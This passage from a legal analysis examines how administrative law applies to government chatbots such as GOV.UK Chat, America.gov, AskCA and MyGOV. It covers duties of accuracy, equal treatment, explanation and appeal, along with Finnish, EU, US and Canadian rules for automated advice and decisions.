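# Government chatbots under administrative law: accuracy, equal treatment, explanation and appeal

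## What government chatbots do and which legal duties apply to them

A government chatbot is a program that a public body or its contractor runs to answer the public's questions in conversation, by text or voice. People use these programs to find out which benefits they can claim, how much tax they owe, whether a visa lets them work, or how to renew a passport. Courts and legislatures developed most of the law that applies to the answers before chatbots existed, for leaflets, counter clerks, telephone helplines and official letters.

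The UK government's press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026) lists questions that its new chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, should be able to handle, including "What free childcare am I entitled to?" and "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" (Pension Credit tops up the income of poorer pensioners.) The second half of the Pension Credit question asks how a rule applies to one person, as a great many questions to government do. Yet the team that built the chatbot states, in the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), that it "does not attempt to provide advice". It is hard to keep information separate from advice in this way, because a pensioner who asks whether she would get the money and reads two paragraphs about income limits will take them as an answer about herself.

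The US federal government's chatbot, America.gov, has the same difficulty. Its website promises better answers to users who give details, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances". But *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that when a reporter tried one of the site's suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, the reply began with a disclaimer that it was not investment, tax or legal advice, then described methods that families typically use.

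### Scripted and generative chatbots

A scripted chatbot uses menus or keywords to select answers that staff wrote in advance. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023), a study of automated guidance across the US federal government, describes one that the Department of Veterans Affairs ran during the pandemic. A veteran who clicked "Benefits and claims" and then a question about extra time to apply for group life insurance got a fixed answer about the extensions. Sam, a chatbot that the federal portal USA.gov put on three of its pages in February 2019, was just as simple. Its makers' paper, *Breaking into Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists free-text questions among the plans for later versions.

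Other scripted chatbots seem more sophisticated. Emma, the assistant of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), accepts questions in the user's own words. Blank and Osofsky found that it matched them to stored text and web pages. The Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant takes the taxpayer through a series of questions and follows a decision tree, a fixed set of branches, to an answer. Both tools give only answers written in advance, so an official could have read them all beforehand.

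A generative chatbot composes each answer when a person asks a question, using a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce new text word by word. For example, a person can ask America.gov how to claim Social Security retirement benefits and be told the earliest age, where to apply and what information to have ready (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). No official wrote that answer, and rephrasing the question may change its wording and occasionally its content. Lawyers cannot approve such answers one by one.

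A language model on its own answers from its training text, so it may give last year's benefit rate or another country's. The usual fix is retrieval-augmented generation. The public body indexes its official pages, often in short passages. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages closest to it in meaning, and the system gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. *About AskCA*, from the California Office of Data and Innovation, describes a chatbot that follows this pattern. The user explains a situation, and the system searches state, federal and county sources in real time and replies with next steps and links. An answer is grounded if the retrieved text supports every statement in it. A grounded answer can still be wrong in law, because the search can miss the page that contains an exception, and an official page can itself be out of date or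 too simple.

### Where governments use them

Many US agencies have to explain the law to the public as well as enforce it, but they lack the staff to do so (Blank and Osofsky, 2025, *Automated Legal Guidance*). That shortage explains much of the appeal of chatbots. USCIS (2015) launched its chatbot Emma in December 2015, when its call centres were receiving many general questions that its website could answer. By 2020 the agency counted more than 35 million inquiries from 11 million users, but call volume had not fallen substantially.

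The newer systems are generative. The Government Digital Service launched GOV.UK Chat in the government's smartphone app on 14 May 2026, after a quiet release in which about 7,800 people asked 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). California's AskCA was still a prototype when *Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool for Californians* (California Governor's Office, 2026) announced it on 9 September and called for volunteer testers. America.gov followed on 29 September 2026. The General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the federal government, runs it, and it draws on more than 29,000 official sources. Its answer about fraud in the 2020 election changed within a day, according to *US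 government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (AFP, 2026). For now it only gives information, but forms, applications and renewals are due by early 2027, according to the site. It would then handle people's claims under the law as well as explain the law to them.

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 27 of 36 member countries used AI in public services in 2025, compared with 22 of 33 two years before. (The United States and Germany supplied no data.) According to the same report, Iceland's chatbot, Askur, handles 90% of citizens' correspondence. *eGovernment Benchmark 2026*, a study for the European Commission by van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues (2026), found that 23% of government portals in the European Union offered live support through an AI chatbot in late 2025, and that most of those chatbots could manage only basic exchanges.

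### Why a public body's answer differs from a company's

A customer who distrusts her bank's chatbot can switch banks. But only the state can grant her citizenship, pay her a state pension or waive a tax penalty, so she cannot switch to another body that explains itself better.

The public body also applies the law it explains. USCIS, which runs Emma, estimates that it decides more than 32,500 requests for immigration benefits on an average day. An applicant has good reason to assume that the agency will apply a rule the way it explains it. Blank and Osofsky regard government explanations as "practically binding" on the public because most people have no lawyer to check the underlying law for them.

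The officials they interviewed disagreed. According to The Regulatory Review's *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance* (2022), they considered automated answers only "information" and said people were not relying on them, or should not be. That position settles whether people should rely on the answers, but not whether they do. The tax-law blog Procedurally Taxing reports an argument from Blank and Osofsky's earlier work that taxpayers may rely more on automated answers than on press releases or printed guides, because the answers seem tailored to them. This is plausible, but nobody measured it there, and the 2023 study included no interviews with users.

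Relying on an accurate but incomplete chatbot answer can harm the user. Blank and Osofsky asked Emma a question on behalf of an imaginary permanent resident who wants to spend eight months abroad nursing a relative. Emma's stored answer was that travel of less than a year usually does not affect permanent resident status. This is true, but the answer omitted that an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence she needs to become a citizen. If she followed the answer, she could keep her status but delay her citizenship by years.

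A company whose chatbot quotes too low a price can choose to honour it. A public body may act only within its legal powers, so a benefits office cannot pay someone who fails the statutory conditions, whatever answer its chatbot gave her. Courts give limited protection against this under the doctrines of estoppel and legitimate expectation, but the person who believed the answer tends to bear the loss. Public bodies warn users of this risk in their terms of use. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Conditions of use* (2026), for example, tell AskCA's users to double-check important information with the agency concerned and to use the chatbot at their own risk.

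### The legal terms

Pension Credit is an entitlement, a benefit or status that the law gives to anyone who meets its conditions, so officials may not refuse a pensioner who qualifies just because money is short or they think her undeserving. GOV.UK Chat's answers about Pension Credit are guidance, which is a public body's explanation of the law and does not itself change anyone's rights. If she claims and the Department for Work and Pensions writes back that her income is too high, the letter contains a decision, an act that settles a person's rights or duties and that the person can usually appeal. Similarly, a web page about tax rates is guidance, while an assessment of what one taxpayer owes is a decision.

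Most of the law's procedural protections apply to decisions. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires fair procedure, including notice and a hearing, before the state takes away life, liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as property under this guarantee and held that New York City had to offer recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The Court has never decided whether people who have only applied for a benefit have the same protection, though several federal appeals courts have held that they do. This matters for chatbots because many people consult them before applying.

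In the United Kingdom, Canada and other common-law countries, the equivalent is procedural fairness, the duty to hear a person and decide without bias. If a benefits office suspects a claimant of hiding a partner's income, it must tell her so and consider her reply, and the official who decides must have no personal stake in the result.

If the office still gets the law wrong, she may be able to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether the court would have made the same decision. If the office turned her down under a condition that appears nowhere in the statute, for instance, the court can set the refusal aside and send the claim back. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints of bad administration and generally recommends a remedy instead of ordering one. A taxpayer who paid a penalty because the tax office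 gave her the wrong deadline might get an apology and her money back through an ombudsman, even where no court would help.

These legal protections begin only when a public body makes a decision, which may never happen for someone who has only talked to a chatbot. A person who reads, wrongly, that she does not qualify will often not apply, so the body makes no decision. She then receives no notice or reasons and has nothing to appeal, and the body's records do not show that it turned anyone away.

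### Four standards

Administrative law supplies four standards for judging a government chatbot: accuracy about entitlements, equal treatment, explanation, and access to appeal. Each extends a duty that public bodies already owe, in some cases further than any court has yet done.

Accuracy about entitlements means that the answer matches the law the body will apply, including any exceptions that matter to the person asking. This requirement rests on the rule that a public body may act only within its powers, so an official cannot add or waive a condition of a benefit by misdescribing it. In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that guidance is unlawful if it misstates the law in a way that leads people who follow it to breach their legal duties, or if it purports to be a full account of the law but gives a misleading picture. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business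 owners answers that contradicted the law, which shows that the first danger is real. Emma's answer about eight months abroad is closer to the second, but a court might well excuse it because a brief reply to a narrow question hardly purports to be a full account.

Equal treatment means that people in the same legal position get equally good answers, whatever their language, disability or way of phrasing a question. In the United States the duty comes from the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In the United Kingdom the main source is the Equality Act 2010. Language is a likely source of unequal treatment, since most of the European chatbots that van der Linden and colleagues assessed work only in the national language and sometimes English.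 Greece's chatbot works in all 24 official EU languages, so the technology is probably not what limits the others.

Explanation means that a person can find out what an answer is based on, in enough detail to check it, and can learn why any later decision went against her. This requirement comes from the duty to give reasons. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to state their grounds briefly when they deny a written application, and the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Baker v. Canada* (1999) that fairness sometimes requires written reasons even where no statute does. Strictly, these duties cover decisions, while a chatbot's answer is normally guidance. The argument for extending them to chatbots is practical, because someone who learns only that she "probably does not qualify" cannot tell whether the chatbot misread her income, used an old threshold or got it right.

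Access to appeal means that the chatbot does not block people from making a claim, challenging a refusal, complaining or reaching an official, and tells them how to do so when they need to. This duty comes from the due process right to a hearing and from statutes that create rights of appeal, such as the UK's Social Security Act 1998, under which claimants can take most benefit decisions to an independent tribunal. In practice, Van der Linden and colleagues found that only 17.3% of the European chatbots could transfer a conversation to a person, and the OECD counted only 8 of 36 countries with a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about AI in government. Appeals have deadlines, commonly a month or two, so a claimant who spends the last week before hers trying to get help from a chatbot without success may lose the right to appeal.

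## Deciding what the chatbot may do and which rules then apply

A public body can use a chatbot for anything from finding a web page to granting a benefit. The legal requirements are light for a chatbot that only finds pages and much heavier for one that grants benefits, so the body should decide what the chatbot will do before buying or building it. It also has to watch for later changes in what the chatbot does. For example, once the team lets a chatbot that explains the conditions for a benefit ask users about their income, the chatbot has a new function and new duties apply.

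### Five functions, from a link to a decision

Suppose a pensioner tells a chatbot that she is 72, lives alone and cannot pay her heating bill. In its most limited role, the chatbot only points her to the official page about Pension Credit. The public body then has roughly the same duties to her as to anyone who uses its search box. The page must be correct and work with a screen reader, and data protection law covers what she typed about herself if the body can link it to her.

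The chatbot might instead state the general rules, for example that Pension Credit tops up weekly income to a set level and that savings above a threshold reduce the payment. That is guidance, so it has to match the law, and someone has to update it when the law changes. General rules are the easiest answers to check, because lawyers can compare them with the statute without knowing who asked, but the pensioner has to work out how the rules apply to her.

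Many users want the chatbot to apply the rules to their own circumstances. If it asks a user for her income and savings and replies that she probably does not qualify, it has done this, and its answer can be wrong because of a question it never asked. Pension Credit pays extra to people with severe disabilities and to carers, so a chatbot that asks only about money will wrongly tell some of them that their income is too high. This is a problem under equality law as well as an error about the benefit. But asking about disability produces health data, which European data protection law allows a public body to process only on special grounds.

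Users are unlikely to notice the missing question. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies administrative procedure, also warns in its recommendation *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) that people may rely too much on answers that seem personal. In the University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab's response to a Finnish government consultation, *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6a §:n muuttamisesta* (2026), Riikka Koulu and Suvi Sankari see a risk that automated services will turn people away from public services they have a right to. Automated services in Finland already include symptom checkers and pre-tests.

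A chatbot can also take an application by filling in the form from the conversation and submitting it. The public body must then identify the applicant and record when the claim arrived, since Pension Credit, for example, can be backdated by no more than three months. It must also make sure that the form matches what the applicant said. If she typed £16,000 of savings and the chatbot entered £1,600, she has made a false statement to the government and may later have to repay money. She therefore needs to see and confirm the completed form before the chatbot submits it. The chatbot also must not demand more than the law requires. Under the US federal rules for food assistance, a household can file an application with little more than a name, an address and a signature, so a chatbot that refused to submit one until the applicant had answered forty questions would break those rules.

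Finally, the chatbot or a program behind it can decide the claim. All the law on notice, reasons and appeals then applies, and the public body also needs legal authority to let a computer decide. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 gives that authority for most benefits by allowing a computer to make decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Where a statute gives a power to an official and doesn't mention computers, it is safest to assume that a person has to exercise it.

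### Chatbots that fetch records and file forms

Malaysia's national services app, MyGOV, has moved through several of these functions in a year. It launched in August 2025 with a chatbot built on a locally developed language model. The team disabled the chatbot almost at once, after it gave what Malay Mail (2025) called "weird answers". A year later, The Star's *MyGOV gets AI agent to make government services easier, says Gobind* (2026) reported that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had announced an AI agent for the app, a program that carries out steps in other systems as well as answering questions. By then the app had 2.9 million users and 52 services from 19 agencies, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Malaysia Tests Agentic AI on MyGOV to Help Complete Government Transactions*. In the ministry's example, the agent is supposed to handle a police fine from the first check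 through to payment.

The technology journalist Alexander Wong tried the new version within days and reported on it in *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (Wong, 2026). When he asked about traffic summonses, the chatbot checked road transport department and police records and gave the results in the conversation. It also found his passport's expiry date, any restriction on his travelling abroad, and records of unclaimed money. But it stated that Malaysian passports last only five years, although a ten-year passport had recently become available. It also stated that the government's fuel subsidy did not cover diesel, although a diesel scheme existed, which would have misled a driver entitled to that subsidy into thinking there was nothing to claim.

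In this small test, the chatbot did better at looking up a passport's expiry date, the task that looks more advanced, than at describing the kinds of passport on offer. This is probably because the expiry date is a single database entry, while the description depends on someone having updated the official text. A public body that has tested its chatbot's record checks still knows little about how well the chatbot explains the law.

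A chatbot that reads a person's records must, above all, establish who is asking and show the records to nobody else. MyGOV asks users for permission to use their identity card number and tells them that the app will not keep the information. In many countries, paying a traffic fine ends the chance to contest it, so a chatbot that takes a driver straight from the summons to the payment page may cause her to give up her right to object without realizing it. The chatbot should tell her about that right before she pays.

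America.gov is due to make the same move in 2027. People can now use it without creating an account or identifying themselves. Oberoi reports that the site's examples of planned services include enrolling in Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, and applying for a passport. Nobody can do either anonymously. Errors could also do more harm, because someone who enrols late in the part of Medicare that pays for doctors generally owes a higher premium for as long as she has the cover. If the chatbot failed to send her form, she could pay more for life. The present version already comes close to handling individual cases, because a user can upload a letter from an agency and ask what it means.

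Some of the AI agents that file forms will belong to members of the public rather than to government. Australia's tax office and benefits agency are preparing for people to reach their services through such agents, according to Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026). Most of the rules below apply to systems that a public body supplies or uses, so they would not make the tax office answerable for what a taxpayer's own agent told her.

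### When an answer counts as a decision

A public body cannot avoid the law on decisions by labelling all of its chatbot's output "information", because courts look at what happened, not the label. Courts have not agreed on what to look for, and two cases about computer output show how much they can differ.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer owed tax and a large sum in interest on it. The tax office wrote that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest, if he paid by a fixed date. He paid on time, but the office then told him that he still owed the interest. An officer had entered details into a system that produced letters from a template, and had not read the letter before it was sent. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the letter contained no decision to waive the interest. In the majority's view, a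 decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and no official had concluded that the taxpayer should pay less.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology changed how agencies make decisions, and that an agency should not be able to disown a clearly worded letter just because nobody had thought about its contents. The dissent suits automated government much better. Under the majority's test, the less attention staff pay to a letter, the freer the agency is to go back on it, which is a strange incentive. But the majority view is the precedent, and the High Court declined to hear an appeal.

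Under that view, a chatbot's statement that a person does not qualify is not a decision, because no official has considered her case. She cannot appeal against it, and if the chatbot tells her that she does qualify, she has not been awarded anything. Australian legislation partly addresses this. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for instance, treats a computer program's output as the responsible official's decision if that official has arranged for the program to make decisions. A benefits agency that set up a chatbot to give information has made no such arrangement.

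American federal courts ask whether the agency has finished deciding and whether legal consequences follow. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed a company to challenge a formal statement that its land contained federally protected waters, partly because a favourable statement would have bound the government for five years. The Corps also issues preliminary statements, which only advise that such waters may be present. A chatbot's "you probably do not qualify" is much more like a preliminary statement, especially where the terms of use include an instruction to check the answer with the agency concerned.

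The Court of Justice of the European Union has taken a much broader view, though under a data protection statute. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender had refused a loan to a German woman after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

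The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would have rights only against the bank, although only the agency could explain the score. Someone who gives up a claim because of a chatbot similarly lacks protection, since there is no refusal to challenge.

Several parts of the *SCHUFA* test are easy to meet. No human takes part in a chatbot's answer, and the Court read "decision" widely enough to include a calculation. If the user has logged in or given identifying details, the chatbot is also processing personal data. A significant effect on the user is harder to establish. SCHUFA's score affected people because a lender nearly always followed it, but the user may be the only person who acts on a chatbot's "you do not qualify", and she remains free to apply. A court could hold that the answer significantly affects her if it leads her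 to give up. The Court's reasoning about gaps supports that, but such a ruling would extend the case.

So the sentence on its own probably counts under neither case, but the design around it can change that, at least in Europe. If the chatbot passes its assessment to a caseworker who agrees with it nearly every time, the situation resembles *SCHUFA*, with a benefits office in place of the bank, and Article 22 should apply. It should also apply if the chatbot refuses to open the application form for anyone it assesses as ineligible, because that shuts the person out as effectively as a refusal. A public body that wants its chatbot's answers to count only as guidance should therefore leave the form open to everyone and keep the chatbot's predictions out of the case file.

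Koulu and Sankari propose another marker, the user's login with a verified identity. Until then she is asking general questions anonymously, but once she has logged in, the authority may be collecting material for a decision about her. They ask whether officials may use the conversation log in a later decision. Any authority that keeps such logs should settle that question before launch.

### Finland's law on automated advice

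Most rules for automated government apply to decisions. Finland also regulates the advice. Section 6a of its Act on the Provision of Digital Services has been in force since 1 May 2023, and its text, in Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), allows an authority to advise people through an automated exchange of messages on six conditions:

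1. The advice does not produce a decision by the authority.
2. The authority has made sure in advance that the content is appropriate.
3. The authority has made sure in advance that the service meets the requirement of good language.
4. The service tells users that they are exchanging messages with an automated system.
5. Users can contact a human being at the authority to continue their business.
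6. Users can save the conversation.

The authority must also monitor the quality of the advice and name a person responsible for doing so. Chatbots already running had 18 months to comply.

A scripted chatbot can meet all six conditions, but a generative one cannot easily meet the second, because officials can review only a sample of its answers in advance. Parliament intended this result. According to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), the bill that would replace the section, the original drafters could not settle who would bear an official's legal responsibility for advice that an AI system composed, and they wanted to see the European Union's rules on AI first.

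The government submitted that bill on 4 June 2026 and intends the law to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible afterwards. The proposed section 6a keeps the duties to tell users that they are not talking to a human, to let them save the conversation and to offer them a human adviser. A new section 6b replaces the advance check of content and language with a requirement that the authority define and carry out measures, before launch, to ensure that the advice meets the legal requirements. The authority must also assess how likely errors and omissions are, how they would affect the people advised, and whether using the chatbot could have discriminatory effects.

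Once the chatbot is running, the authority must monitor it and promptly correct any fault that could endanger someone's legal protection. It must also document the main steps it has taken and name the people responsible. Public employees who carry out these tasks would be liable under the criminal law for officials, but could not lose their posts under it. A chatbot already in use on the starting date would stay under the old section 6a until the authority made more than minor changes to it.

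In *Valtiovarainministeriön lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi VN/12980/2025* (2026), the Finnish Centre for Pensions (Eläketurvakeskus) supported the change and noted that the Act also applies to pension institutions when they advise customers automatically. The Finnish Parliamentary Ombudsman (2026) considered it necessary in principle to have rules that permit such advice.

Koulu and Sankari were much more critical of the draft that the government circulated in the spring. They wrote that it contained no measurable standard of quality and so gave authorities little help in buying a good system. Its main response to the problem of wrong answers was that human advisers make mistakes too. The draft also removed the condition that advice must not produce a decision. The ministry had called this change purely technical, but Koulu and Sankari objected because most of a person's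 legal remedies depend on there being a decision.

The bill that reached parliament still drops the condition, but it amends section 3 of the Act to clarify that other legislation governs automated decisions on cases. An authority therefore could not rely on the new section 6a to let a chatbot decide. The complaint about quality remains largely justified, because section 6b requires an authority to estimate how often its chatbot will be wrong but sets no maximum error rate. The pressure to set a sensible limit would come from the named officials' own liability, which may make some of them careful and others unwilling to launch anything.

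### European rules on AI and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, has one rule that covers nearly all generative government chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required the provider to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that it tells them, no later than the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The rule makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Relying on that exception would be a mistake for most public bodies, because their users include people who have never knowingly used a chatbot, and one line of text is enough to comply. A scripted chatbot that follows fixed branches will usually fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output.

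The heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems for examining visa, asylum and residence applications. According to the Finnish Government, it does not generally cover taxation, and it does not cover customs duties, the population register or most business permits. A tax chatbot and a benefits chatbot may therefore face very different obligations even if they run on the same software.

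In ordinary language, a chatbot that tells a pensioner she probably does not qualify for a benefit evaluates her eligibility, while one that only lists the income limits does not. A system that evaluates eligibility can still fall outside the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence a decision, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Finnish Government thinks that advice may sometimes fit this exception, depending on the subject, the level of detail and what the authority later does with the information. Koulu and Sankari reply that some advice services are certainly high-risk, either because of the field in which an authority uses them or because they profile people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as her health or finances.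 An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and it is hard to see how a chatbot could give personal advice about a means-tested benefit without evaluating someone's finances.

The exception also fits poorly with the way chatbots cause harm. If a wrong answer stops the pensioner from applying, she loses the money, but the chatbot has influenced no decision because nobody made one. A public body would be wise to treat any benefits chatbot that asks for personal facts as high-risk.

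The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, document the system and build it to keep logs. The body that uses it must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and register the use. Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, which includes identifying the groups likely to be affected and deciding what to do if the risks materialise. An authority that builds its own chatbot, or puts its name on someone else's, can also count as the provider and have both sets of duties.

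These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, and the planned date for Annex III systems became December 2027. In April 2026, while negotiations were still open, Koulu and Sankari expected the duties to start on that later date. They criticised Finland for timing its own reform to fall before the duties apply. Systems already in use when the duties start need not comply until someone changes them significantly, although the original Act sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A Finnish benefits chatbot launched in early 2027 could therefore run for more than three years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

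Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and *SCHUFA* treats it as a prohibition that protects people whether or not they invoke it. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A benefits office has no contract with a claimant. Consent is also a weak basis, because a person who needs the money is hardly free to refuse, and the Finnish Government considers consent generally unsuitable as a basis for authorities' use of personal data. The office therefore needs legislation that authorises automated decisions. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, the bill that also produced section 6a, proposed such a legal basis. The resulting chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure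 Act allows an authority to automate decisions that follow from rules its officials have laid down in advance, which excludes decisions based on a language model's own assessment of a claim.

Neither version of section 6a provides such a basis for advice. If a Finnish chatbot's advice affected someone so strongly that *SCHUFA* applied, the authority would therefore breach the GDPR unless another statute provided the basis. The ministry's spring draft dealt with this by requiring each authority to ensure that its advice never had such an effect. Koulu and Sankari asked whether this meant that authorities may not profile users at all. That is a fair question, since the ministry promoted the reform as a way to give people more personal advice.

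The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. It permits most significant automated decisions if the person affected can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

### Rules in the United States and Canada

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who run it, provide human oversight, offer affected people a way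 to appeal, and seek feedback from users. They had a year to comply. After that, they must stop using any high-impact system that does not, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

America.gov currently probably falls below this threshold, because no agency bases a decision on what it tells a user. The phrase "decisions or actions" does not specify whose, so the user's own action is arguably enough. But the agencies' narrower reading is likely to prevail, because the memorandum is a White House instruction to agencies and expressly creates no rights that a member of the public could enforce in court. If in 2027 the site starts to check whether an applicant is eligible before it sends a form, and the receiving agency relies on the check, there would be a strong case for calling it high-impact.

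The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires governmental agencies that offer the public an AI system to tell people, before or when they interact with it, that they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and in plain language. Unlike the EU, Texas requires it even where the use of AI would be obvious, so agencies do not have to decide what an ordinary user would notice. The duty applies to chatbots that only direct people to web pages as well as those that take applications.

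Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019 and revised in 2025, binds federal departments. It covers systems that make an administrative decision or a "related assessment" about a client. A related assessment includes ranking or screening applications for an official, so the Directive still applies when a person makes the final decision. On its ordinary reading, the Directive does not cover an answer that only informs the user.

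A department whose system falls under the Directive completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launch and publishes the result. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, its data and its likely effects, and the score places the system at one of four levels. The requirements for outside review, notice, explanation and staff training increase with the level. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. Of the instruments here, this one shows a project team most directly which rules apply, because the team can fill in the questionnaire during design and see which requirements each added function would bring.

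The American text that best fits chatbots specifically is ACUS Recommendation 2022-3, on automated legal guidance, which is not binding. Blank and Osofsky studied the subject for ACUS, which adopted the recommendation in June 2022. It has 20 paragraphs. In the early ones, which concern whether to have such a tool at all, ACUS advises agencies to weigh the benefit of plain language against the danger of oversimplifying the law. ACUS also says that a tool should not displace other ways of finding out what the law is. It recommends that agencies publish their procedures for writing and reviewing the tool's content, and let both their own staff and outside researchers evaluate it.

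On access, agencies should test the tool with the people who will use it, write in language they understand, and connect users to a human representative if the tool cannot answer or they have trouble using it. Under the paragraphs on transparency, agencies should tell users where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, and link to the statutes, rules and rulings behind the answer. Agencies should also disclose how they use the data they collect, correct errors promptly, keep a searchable public archive of changes, and let users report mistakes. Where necessary, the tool should make clear that it is not human. The last three paragraphs cover written records and whether people may rely on the guidance.

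ACUS wrote this guidance a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and its advice on what to publish doesn't fit generative chatbots well. ACUS says an agency should publish every question and answer if its tool gives programmed responses, or explain publicly how the learning works if the tool learns to answer differently over time. A generative chatbot has no list of answers to publish, and it can give two people different answers on the same afternoon without having learned anything in between. The closest equivalent would be to publish the official pages it draws on, the standing instructions the agency gives the model, and the test questions with their results.

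### Which rules apply to which function

The table covers a generative chatbot that deals with a public benefit. "If relied on" means the rule applies when officials base a decision largely on the chatbot's output. Where the law is unsettled, the entries follow the interpretations argued for above.

| Rule | Pointing to a page | Stating general rules | Applying rules to a person's facts | Taking in an application | Deciding |
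|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, section 6a (since May 2023) | Yes, but the advance check is hard to meet | Yes, but the advance check is hard to meet | Yes, but the advance check is hard to meet | For any advice given on the way | No; chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act applies |
| Finland, proposed sections 6a and 6b (planned for January 2027) | Yes | Yes | Yes | For any advice given on the way | No; chapter 8b applies |
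| EU AI Act, disclosure (since August 2026) | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, if people interact with it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (planned for December 2027) | No | No | Probably | If it screens applicants | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | If relied on, or if it blocks an application | If relied on, or if it blocks an application | Yes, if no human takes a real part |
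| US OMB memorandum M-25-21 (federal agencies) | No | Probably not | If relied on | If relied on | Yes |
| Texas disclosure duty (since January 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people interact with it |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making (federal departments) | No | No | If it feeds into a decision | If it assesses the application | Yes |
| ACUS Recommendation 2022-3 (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | For any guidance given on the way | No |

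## Writing answers that state the law correctly

A generative chatbot often misstates the law for reasons largely unrelated to its language model. GOV.UK Chat is a useful example for tracing such errors because the Government Digital Service publishes many of its engineering notes.

Most of the examples below concern the winter fuel payment, which gives pensioners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland £100 to £300 towards their heating. (Scotland has its own version.) The government pays it to nearly all pensioners, then takes it back from those with higher incomes through a tax charge under section 57 of the Finance Act 2026. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, sets out the conditions in *PAYE14020*, a page in one of its staff manuals. A pensioner must repay the whole amount if her total income for the tax year is over £35,000, whatever her partner's income. She is exempt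 if she received any of five means-tested benefits, including Pension Credit and Universal Credit, in a set week in September.

### Choosing and splitting the official pages

The UK government's website has more than 700,000 pages. In *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of the 2025 pilot, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes a filter that cuts these to about 100,000. The filter is mainly meant to keep out personal data, so it removes whole types of document likely to contain it. It also removes material unsuited to a chatbot.

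GOV.UK Chat does not use HMRC's manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). That is understandable, since the manuals are technical and HMRC writes them for tax officials. But the winter fuel exemption is on a page in those manuals, so the chatbot may miss it.

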